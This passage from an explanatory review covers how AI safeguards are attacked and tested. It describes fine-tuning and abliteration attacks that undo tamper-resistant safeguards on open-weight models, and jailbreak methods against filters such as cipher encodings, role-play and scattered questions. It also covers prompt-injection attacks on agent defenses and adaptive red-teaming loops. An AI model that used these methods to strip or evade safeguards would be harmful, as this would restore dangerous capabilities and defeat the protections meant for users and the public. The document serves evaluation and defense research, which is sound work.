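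Averaging over runs can hide a successful attack. If two runs leave accuracy at 25% and the third raises it to 65%, the average is 38%, which suggests the defense mostly held, although the attacker now has a model with nearly all the knowledge back. Averaging over different attacks has the same problem, as with circuit breakers. Suppose 26 attacks fail completely and the two LoRA attacks restore the full 70.5%. The average over all 28 is about 28%, only three points above guessing. Qi and colleagues criticize the TAR paper for this because its main table gave the average. The paper showed the individual results in a chart, but a reader who saw only the table could not tell that a popular kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute had worked.

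### Changing the training code and settings

Qi and colleagues then replaced the developers' training code with a standard trainer from the AI company Hugging Face, keeping the same data and main settings. Attacks on RepNoise became more consistent and left the protected model as vulnerable as the unprotected one. Attacks on TAR also generally became more stable and more successful. The two trainers differ in small ways, such as which parts of each example count toward the training loss, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

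Qi and colleagues then made a change aimed at TAR in particular. In the attacks that tended to fail, the model's error jumped sharply in the first few steps because the gradients there were enormous. Those steps had probably moved the weights so far that they wrecked the model. The routine remedy is to start with a very low learning rate and raise it gradually. One of the original attacks had done this over 30 steps. They extended it to 100 and then let the rate decline slowly instead of holding it constant. The jump largely disappeared, and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.

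So the protection seems to have depended on the attacker training badly at the start, even though Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss to avoid a defense that worked only in the first few steps. Their paper contains another sign of this, because where TAR kept hazardous accuracy low after an attack, the attacked model also did badly on ordinary questions. They considered this acceptable because preserving the model's general ability is the attacker's problem. That is true, but an attacker who ends up with a ruined model will see that the training run went wrong and adjust the settings. A tester should do the same, and treat an attack that destroys general ability as unfinished.

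Looking at why the attack on TAR failed led almost directly to a better attack, whereas trying combinations of settings at random might have taken many runs to find a good one. The same thing happened when Schwinn and Geisler read the failed answers from circuit breakers.

### Knowledge that harmless training restores

Like RMU, both RepNoise and TAR also failed when the model was retrained on text that does not contain the missing knowledge. Retraining a RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Qi and colleagues retrained a TAR model using only the biology text that its developers had chosen for it to retain, and its accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered.

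The RepNoise result is the more convincing of the two, because a hundred ordinary questions and answers can hardly have taught the model how to answer harmful ones. TAR's retain set is a large collection of biology texts, which another language model sorted by whether they concerned cellular biology. Some of these texts may be relevant to the test questions, so the model could have learned part of the material from them. Still, a developer can't stop an attacker from using ordinary biology texts, so the result matters for security either way.

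The format of the questions also affected scores. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions in the benchmark's standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's conversation format and had GPT-4o or people read the answers, accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a lot of the material they wanted the model to forget. They cleaned the data and released a second version, which no longer had this weakness.

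### What the protection cost

But this made the second version worse in ordinary use. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and often got nonsense. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate how improbable the answers were, with higher scores meaning more garbled text. The unprotected model scored 3.8, the first version of TAR 5.0 and the second 16.4.

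They also ran a wider set of standard tests. The first four rows of the table give percentage accuracy on general knowledge, school mathematics, mixed reasoning and programming. The last two rows give the percentage of harmful requests the model answered.

| Test | Unprotected Llama-3-8B | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
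| BBH | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The TAR paper used MMLU to measure the loss of general knowledge, found that accuracy fell by about 12 points, and described this as a modest trade-off. But a model can do fairly well on multiple-choice questions and still be unable to write a coherent solution to a school mathematics problem. The lost abilities also make the security results harder to interpret, because it is much easier to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model that can't do much else.

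The last two rows show that TAR weakened the model's existing refusals. Training the model to forget biology evidently disrupted its earlier training to refuse harmful requests in general. A developer who measured only hazardous biology knowledge would have missed this.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The abstract of the original TAR paper says that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". A later version, revised after the re-tests, says hundreds of steps. The test also changed. The revised paper reports 26 attacks of 500 steps each and averages three runs with different seeds for each attack. Its average biology accuracy is 35.2%, compared with 31.3% in the original.

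Tamirisa and colleagues deserve credit for explaining the contaminated data and the seed fault in an appendix, publishing corrected models and narrowing the claim. Their own experiments also support the new limit of 500 steps. In five repeats of a 1,000-step attack, the attacker's error stayed high for the first 500 steps every time and varied a good deal after that.

The smaller claim is more accurate than the first, but the revised test ends at about the point where the protection becomes unreliable. An attacker has no reason to stop there, and 1,000 steps take only about twice as long as 500. Better settings might also break the protection within 500 steps, since the 26 attacks did not include the gentler start that worked so well for Qi and colleagues.

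For at least two months, the available abstract claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, and copies of that version will remain in circulation. Anyone relying on a safeguard paper should check whether a later version has changed the claim, and compare the versions' tests as well as their abstracts.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

In all of these tests, the attacker retrained the model. Kuo and colleagues attacked TAR and SEAM without retraining them, since a model that refuses a harmful request may still be able to answer it.

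SEAM makes harmful retraining damage the model. For a harmful text and a harmless one, training calculates the gradients $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{benign}}$, which show how the weights would have to change to fit each text better. It then lowers their cosine similarity,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}=\cos\big(g_{\text{harm}},\,g_{\text{benign}}\big),$$

so that the two point in opposite directions. Each step an attacker takes toward harmful answers should then make the model worse at everything else. But this happens only if the attacker takes such steps.

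The main attack, called abliteration, requires no fine-tuning. It compares representations to find the direction associated with refusal, much as the attack on RMU did, and then edits the weights of one layer to remove that direction. Kuo and colleagues tried every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama at three strengths, producing 96 edited models. They counted a request as answered if any of the 96 gave a harmful answer. The table shows attack success rates in percent on three sets of harmful requests, before and after abliteration.

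| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM offered almost no protection on two of the three sets. The attacked model remained useful, with its MMLU accuracy falling only from 63.0% to 61.5% when a single edit was applied to all questions. Prefilling, the other simple attack tested, was much less effective, raising success on HarmBench only to 10%.

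TAR may not have held up as well on HarmBench as it appears to have. Before any attack, harmful requests succeeded 29% of the time, four times the rate for the model with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues had also found a higher rate for TAR, 31.4% compared with 14.7% for ordinary refusal training. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the unprotected model, so some of its failures to give harmful answers may reflect a general loss of ability.

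The figures for TAR are also inconsistent. Another table in the same paper gives 77% on HarmBench for what its caption describes as the same full search. Abliteration succeeded against TAR on 76% of BeaverTails requests with a small Gemma model, but on 16% with a Llama model of similar size. TAR's resistance to this attack probably depends heavily on the model and the details of training, which would make 33% an unreliable estimate.

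Kuo and colleagues trained the version of TAR meant to preserve refusals, for which its developers had claimed only a small benefit. They did not test whether abliteration restores biology knowledge in the version meant to remove it. It might, since removing a direction worked on RMU.

SEAM's designers assumed an attacker who retrains the model, so abliteration falls outside their claims. Tamirisa and colleagues defined their attacker more broadly, as someone with limited computing power who can modify the weights directly in any way. Abliteration fits that description and takes much less computation than fine-tuning. They tested only against fine-tuning and listed this as a limitation, but a reader of their threat model would reasonably have expected protection against other edits.

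A separate experiment suggests that SEAM may have trouble even with the attack it was designed for. When Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmful data, the attack's success rate on BeaverTails was 73.4% with SEAM, 76.6% without it, and 50.4% with TAR. They trained SEAM on different data than its developers did, so a poor copy could explain the result. It is therefore a better reason to re-test an official model than to judge the method.

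Kuo and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness by simulating abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. Their method cut the attack's success rate on the small Gemma model from 93% to 49% when used alone, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. On the larger Llama model, it gave no protection against fine-tuning unless they combined it with TAR. Simulating an attack during training therefore gives some protection against that attack, but an attacker can look for one that the developers did not simulate.

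### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR, RepNoise and SEAM all start with a model that has already learned dangerous material. An alternative is to remove that material from the training data so the model never learns it. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject, which takes more data and training than restoring knowledge it already has. Removing a refusal direction would not help the attacker, because the model would have little dangerous knowledge to reveal.

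For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers reported no loss of unrelated abilities, whereas TAR had damaged them.

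The figures for data filtering and TAR are not directly comparable, because a training step can involve more or less text and the attacks differed. But the attacker in *Deep Ignorance* trained directly on the missing subject, the most favorable data an attacker could have, while attackers broke TAR and RepNoise using harmless text. This difference in the kind of data makes it far more believable that filtered models actually lack the knowledge.

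O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous fact if someone supplies it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. An attacker who already has the right documents might therefore get a good deal of help without retraining the model. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't fix an existing model. It works better against specialist knowledge found in identifiable documents than against harmful behavior that draws on ordinary skills, such as writing a persuasive fraudulent email.

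The models' developers reported this resistance themselves, as TAR's developers did with its first results. An outside test should start with the methods that defeated TAR: several seeds, standard training code, learning-rate warmup, LoRA, and a search over learning rates. It should continue until the model regains the knowledge or the budget runs out, and report the smallest successful attack in steps, tokens and computing time. That would give open models something closer to a safe's rating, which states how long the safe resists a given set of tools.

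## Testing jailbreak filters

Filters protect only models that a developer runs on its own servers. But the developer can retrain or replace a filter without changing the model, so an attack that works now may not keep working.

An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it. To defeat a system with both, an attacker needs a prompt that passes the input filter and gets the model to comply, and the resulting answer must pass the output filter and still be useful.

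### The price of a stricter filter

Most filters give each text a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them for help with a weapon. The table shows what might happen at two thresholds.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | 500 |
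| Strict | 99 | 1 | 10,000 |

The strict setting catches 19 more harmful requests and blocks 9,500 more harmless ones, or 500 for each extra catch. It blocks only 1% of harmless requests, but harmful requests are so rare that about 99% of everything it blocks is harmless. That tradeoff may be acceptable for a filter meant to stop help with nerve agents, but not for one meant to stop rude jokes. Judging a filter therefore requires both its catch rate and the rate of harmless requests it blocks.

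The example also assumes one try per request. An attacker who keeps rewriting a request will get it past the strict filter much more often than the 1 time in 100 that a single try succeeds.

### Perplexity filters and readable attacks

The perplexity filters of 2023 relied on a peculiarity of GCG, whose suffixes look like gibberish. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

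$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested two versions of the filter. One scored the whole prompt, and the other scored it in short windows so that the ordinary text in a long message would not mask a strange suffix.

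The researchers tested their filters adaptively by adding a penalty for high perplexity to GCG's objective and raising the penalty as far as they could before the attack stopped working. The resulting prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The 20% may reflect GCG's weakness at writing fluent text more than the filter's strength.

In October 2023, about a month later, two papers, both called *AutoDAN*, presented attacks that produce readable text. *AutoDAN: Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* generated suffixes with a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal user prompts, so the attack text was more predictable than a typical user prompt. A filter would have had to block over 90% of normal prompts to push the attack's success rate below 60%.

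The other *AutoDAN* (2023), subtitled *Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models*, rewrites prompts at the level of meaning instead of tokens. A perplexity filter greatly weakened GCG but had no effect on this attack or on DAN, a well-known handwritten jailbreak. Testers could have found this weakness by running a few old handwritten jailbreaks through the filter.

Perplexity filters also block some harmless text. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, cites a 2023 finding by Alon and Kamfonas that a filter based on perplexity alone could have a high false positive rate. A language model can assign low probability to code, web addresses and mathematics.

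Developers can still reasonably use a perplexity filter to block gibberish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that such a filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens, but poorly against one that wrote normal sentences. The filter may require no extra computation, since a model already calculates the necessary probabilities. However, GCG's failure against it is not evidence of general robustness.

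### Small classifiers and planted instructions

A trained classifier can learn more than one warning sign, but it may still depend on how a text looks. A simple change in prompt formatting reportedly defeated the usual example, Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, soon after its release in July 2024, though the details are unconfirmed. Dependence on how text looks would plausibly explain this, because a small classifier may fail to recognize oddly formatted words that a large chat model can still read.

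Better evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who tested four filters in October 2025. Three (Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small classifiers built on BERT, an older type of language model, and trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. An automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The test used the PromptGuard that Meta described in a May 2025 paper, so the result may not apply to the 2024 model.

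These tests concerned prompt injection, not jailbreaks in the sense used so far. In prompt injection, an attacker targets a user by planting instructions in material that a model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a calendar entry. Many successful injections looked like routine office notices and contained no harmful wording. Whether such a notice is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and a classifier cannot determine either from the text alone.

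A request for help with a chemical weapon gives a filter more evidence, because the subject is suspicious whoever asks. The figures therefore can't be read directly as success rates for jailbreaks. The search also received each filter's confidence score, which an attacker can use to check whether a change helped even when the filter still blocks the text. Ordinary customers rarely get these scores. But people did not necessarily need them, since human participants produced 123 successful injections even under the strictest setting.

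Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors did not solve the problem, and that detectors already blocked more harmless material than other defenses. They still consider them worth having because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are much larger than the BERT-based filters, and people have spent far more time attacking them in public. They are named after a written constitution that lists permitted and prohibited kinds of content. For example, the chemistry constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and prohibits helping to purify restricted chemicals.

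In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) turn these rules into training data. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers also translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and use a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, they add many harmless requests from contractors so that the classifiers learn not to block them.

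The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts. Its training covers prompts that try to set up a code between the user and the model, since a coded answer might get past the output classifier. The output classifier predicts after every token whether the complete answer will turn out harmful. Its training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big),$$

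where $y$ is 1 if the full answer of $T$ tokens is harmful and 0 if not, and $t_{1:T'}$ is the part written so far. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ penalizes wrong predictions, especially confident ones. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, with weight $\lambda$, and steadies the training. If the predicted probability of harm crosses the threshold at any token, the system stops the answer there. It can't take back what the user has already read, so an early warning is worth more than an accurate verdict at the end.

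Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon needs correct, detailed help with many separate steps. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would have a $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, chance of getting all ten. They present a calculation of this kind only as an illustration, and it makes the defense look stronger than it is, because a real attacker could retry a failed step or look for the answer elsewhere.

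### Three tests of different systems

The first public results came from three tests, which are easy to mistake for tests of one system. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and the accompanying paper by Sharma and colleagues together show what each test covered.

| Test | Classifiers | Claude model protected | Harmless requests blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Prototype | 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | About 44% of all traffic refused | No universal jailbreak |
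| Automated test | Improved version | 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | Success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% |
| Public demo, February 2025 | Chemical-weapons version | 3.5 Sonnet, release not stated | Not stated | One universal jailbreak |

The bounty result is impressive, but the prototype that participants attacked refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for any company to sell. The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from a later version, which the bounty participants never attacked. Sharma and colleagues are clear about this, but their abstract gives the 3,000 hours and the 0.38% a few sentences apart, so a hasty reader could think both describe the same system.

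Anthropic invited 405 people to the bounty and explained the system's architecture to them. It counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. The published figure of more than 3,000 hours is cautious. Sharma and colleagues' average estimate, based on usage logs and participants' own reports, was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

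To grade the answers, the researchers had an unprotected model answer the same ten questions and made a checklist of technical details from its answers. A participant's answer counted if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, but nine met it on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

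The participants mostly succeeded by exploiting the checklist rather than by defeating the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was practically harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the listed details. The scores therefore probably overstate the number of dangerous answers, although the checklist may also have missed some.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report, because the classifier had worked. That is a fair way to judge the classifier, but a real attacker would have kept the text, so a test also has to cover the software around the filter.

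The automated test used 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, including some meant to get around classifiers and some that used techniques absent from the training data. Nobody revised a prompt after the classifiers blocked it, so the test was static, though unusually varied.

The classifiers seemed to inconvenience ordinary users only slightly. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so chemists and their students are the most likely to be affected. The classifiers also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

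### The public demo

The demo, open from 3 to 10 February 2025, let anyone try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and change the method considerably for some questions. The other two participants used methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

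Anthropic's estimate of 3,700 hours covers only the 339 demo participants who passed at least one level, and who together held more than 300,000 chats. In all, 13,960 people tried the demo, for an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The bounty's figure of 183 counts only people whom the classifiers blocked several times, so it isn't comparable with the demo's headcount.

Some successful participants hid the meaning of the answer from the output classifier, for example by having the model write in ciphers or replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. The output classifier judged each answer without the prompt that produced it, and an answer in code can look harmless without the key. The input classifier was supposed to catch prompts that set up such a code, but it missed some. Other successful participants used role-play.

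Anthropic points out that the demo made attacks easier in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious accounts and patch weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, but participants had only a week, and Anthropic didn't announce the prizes until two days after the demo opened.

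Before the demo, Anthropic had said that its classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak but should make finding one take much more effort. Finding one in a week does not refute that claim, but it does show that the bounty's result of no universal jailbreaks did not hold in a public test of a different version.

### Later generations

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another bounty, with rewards of up to $25,000, for an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bounty closed that month, and the participants moved to a new program for Claude Opus 4.

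Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report how well four successive designs resisted paid attackers. The oldest guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results probably come at least partly from the May bounty. They call an attack high-risk if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and universal only if it gets detailed answers to all eight.

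| System | Model protected | Attack queries | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

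The four universal jailbreaks against the oldest design took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' estimates. Many exploited the same weakness as in the demo. Some scattered a question through a long, harmless-looking document and had the model reassemble it, while others disguised the answer. The exchange classifier counters this by checking the answer together with the prompt, which contains the key to any code used in the answer. The only universal jailbreak found against it took 100 hours to find.

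Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of the questions in a difficult science test correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one of these attacks and 49% under another. By forcing attackers to disguise their requests, a filter can thus make answers worse even when it fails to block them. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

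The exchange classifier took 50% more computing than the classifiers it replaced, so the later designs check traffic in two stages. In the production-grade system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the numbers that Claude already calculates while writing. It costs almost nothing and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges the final score is

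$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either alone. This setup also eases the tradeoff described earlier. A false alarm from the probe leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so a high rate of false alarms at that stage is acceptable. But an attack that the probe misses never reaches the larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra computing is roughly 1%.

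Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries on the production-grade system and found one high-risk attack. That is the lowest rate in the table, but it is based on a single attack. At the oldest design's rate, the same number of queries would yield at most one high-risk attack about 12% of the time. The rates also depend on who sent the queries and how carefully, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards after testing the exchange classifier.

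The count of zero universal jailbreaks also depends on a demanding definition. Cunningham and colleagues at one point define a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a method that works on a majority of the questions in a subject. By that definition, every high-risk attack in the table would count. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

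### Outside tests of deployed filters

Outsiders usually can't inspect a company's filters, so McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built an open-source system with input and output filters and attacked it. They found that a general language model, given instructions and a few examples, made a better filter than ShieldGemma, an openly available model trained for the job. In Anthropic's own tests, however, its trained classifiers did better than a prompted model. Special training evidently helps only if it suits the attacks the filter will face.

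Government testers have had closer access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that testers from the US and British government AI security institutes found universal jailbreaks tailored to the company's defenses, including some that split harmful text into innocent-looking fragments. The testers also built software that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic used the results to improve its filters.

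That software still needed a jailbreak to start from. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) got past the classifier without one. Earlier automated attacks needed gradients or confidence scores to tell whether a change to the prompt had helped. Deployed filters reveal only whether they blocked a request, and a strong one blocks nearly every early attempt, so the attacker can't tell which changes are helping.

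Their method gets around this by starting with garbled versions of a harmful request, which the filter blocks less often, and gradually making them clearer. It concentrates on versions near the filter's threshold, where a small improvement can change whether the filter blocks the request. The search produces a prefix that also works on questions it never used. The researchers withheld the prefixes for real systems and some details of the method.

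*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the results on unfamiliar questions about biological misuse. Scores are the percentage of expected technical details in the best of 50 tries at each question.

| Target | Best score | Queries to find the prefix | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 39.9% | 660,000 | $330 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, with better prompting | 80.4% | 660,000 | $330 |
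| GPT-5's input classifier | 94.3% | 800,000 | $210 |

Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. One automated search used about as many queries as all the paid attackers together had sent to the oldest system in the earlier table. The search cost a little over 1% of the $25,000 Anthropic had offered for a universal jailbreak.

The low cost does not include the expertise the attack required. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with their help. They also used a human-written jailbreak to overcome the model's own refusals, which they consider the easier part. Most importantly, their accounts were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who triggered the filter so many times would probably lose access long before the search finished.

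For that reason, Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring many requests together. A system that tracks accounts over time could detect a pattern of thousands of similar attempts, which a filter that judges each exchange separately cannot. A company that relies on such monitoring should test it too, including against attackers who spread their queries over many accounts.

This test targeted the system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. Anthropic began testing the production-grade system on that model's traffic four days later, so the attack may have defeated an older version. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later ran 25 harmful biology prompts against the latest deployed classifier. The same type of attack evaded it 92% to 100% of the time on three Claude models and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%. The ciphers and riddles used in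 the earlier attacks had reduced ability far more. Both companies had developed measures against the attack by then, but a test of the classifier alone would not show the effect of any that monitor accounts.

Filters have made jailbreaking slower. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, December 2025) reported that testers needed about 5 hours to obtain help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. For some models, the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The testers still succeeded against every system. They were specialists, so these times don't show how long an amateur would need.

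### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to block dangerous work on cyberattacks. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The government acted after learning of a reported bypass, in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both for everyone.

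In a statement quoted at the time by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it understood the problem to be a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It later said in its relaunch announcement that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. It also judged that the bypass reached only probably harmless requests, which the safeguards blocked as a safety margin. These are the company's own judgments, although it says that government testers found both the old and new safeguards very strong.

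If that account is right, a success rate alone would have exaggerated the failure, because getting a blocked request past the filter doesn't necessarily produce dangerous help. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much they add to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Programmers whose requests are wrongly flagged therefore get a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, which makes a strict threshold more tolerable.

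## Building a test that adapts to the defense

The defenses described so far work in different ways, but one procedure can test them all. The tester works out what the defense relies on, decides how much access the attacker gets, and picks and tunes attacks to exploit that reliance. The tester then checks the test for faults and has people try to break the defense. Nasr and colleagues, whose October 2025 study appears at USENIX Security in 2026, carried out most of these steps on twelve defenses.

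### What the defense relies on

Most defenses depend on an assumption about the attack. A perplexity filter, for example, works only if attack text is harder to predict than ordinary text. The tester should write the assumption down as a plain, falsifiable statement, then look for attacks that violate it.

MELON, for example, defends agents (models that can use tools such as email or a calendar) against prompt injection. It runs the agent on the user's request and records the agent's actions. It then runs the agent again, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarize the material the tools returned. If the agent repeats any of its earlier actions, MELON treats the material as an attack, because the second run didn't include the user's request. This works only if a planted instruction has the same effect in both runs.

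An automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defense, because some planted instructions happened to take effect only in the first run. When they gave the search full details of MELON's paper and code, it soon produced instructions that had different effects in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the text under inspection, and flags the text if the model fails. This method depends on an attack disrupting whatever the model is doing. The successful attacks kept the form of the original task but changed what its terms meant, so the model still repeated the key.

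### How much access to give the attacker

The tester should first attack with the level of access that the defense is claimed to withstand, then with one level more. If the claim covers customers who see only finished text, the second test might add output probabilities or gradients. An attack that succeeds only with the extra access doesn't disprove the claim, but it may mean that an attack without that access will be found later. Schwinn and Geisler defeated circuit breakers through the input embeddings in July 2024, and by October 2025 ordinary text prompts worked just as well. If an attack that the tester has seen work on an undefended model fails even with the extra access, the original claim becomes more believable.

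A safeguard for open-weight models already has to withstand the highest level of access, so the tester can instead increase the budget or allow more kinds of change, such as editing the weights directly as well as fine-tuning them.

### Four kinds of attack with a common loop

Nasr and colleagues describe their attacks as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes prompts, scores the results, selects the most promising prompts and uses them to update the next proposals. The four kinds of attack differ mainly in how they propose prompts.

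The gradient attack was ordinary GCG, and the researchers used it on only one defense. They consider gradient attacks unreliable for language models because a small change in wording can alter a model's behavior unpredictably. They recommend attacks that work directly on text.

In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training is given the methods section of the defense's paper and writes a prompt. It receives the defended system's response and a score, then tries again. It gets five tries per session and 32 sessions per request. Training then adjusts the model to produce more prompts like the high-scoring ones. Against Data Sentinel, the attack made almost no progress at first, then found a few partial successes and improved quickly. A tester who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that the defense was robust.

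The search attack keeps a pool of prompts and has a language model rewrite the better ones, using up to 800 queries per scenario. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10, because without some measure of partial progress the search would be little better than random guessing.

For the human attack, the researchers ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

None of these techniques was fundamentally new. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

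| Defense | What it does | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Same | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts representations of harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
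| StruQ | Trains the model on sample injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample injections | Search | 96% |
| Four filters | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Search | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares two runs | Search, informed | 95% |

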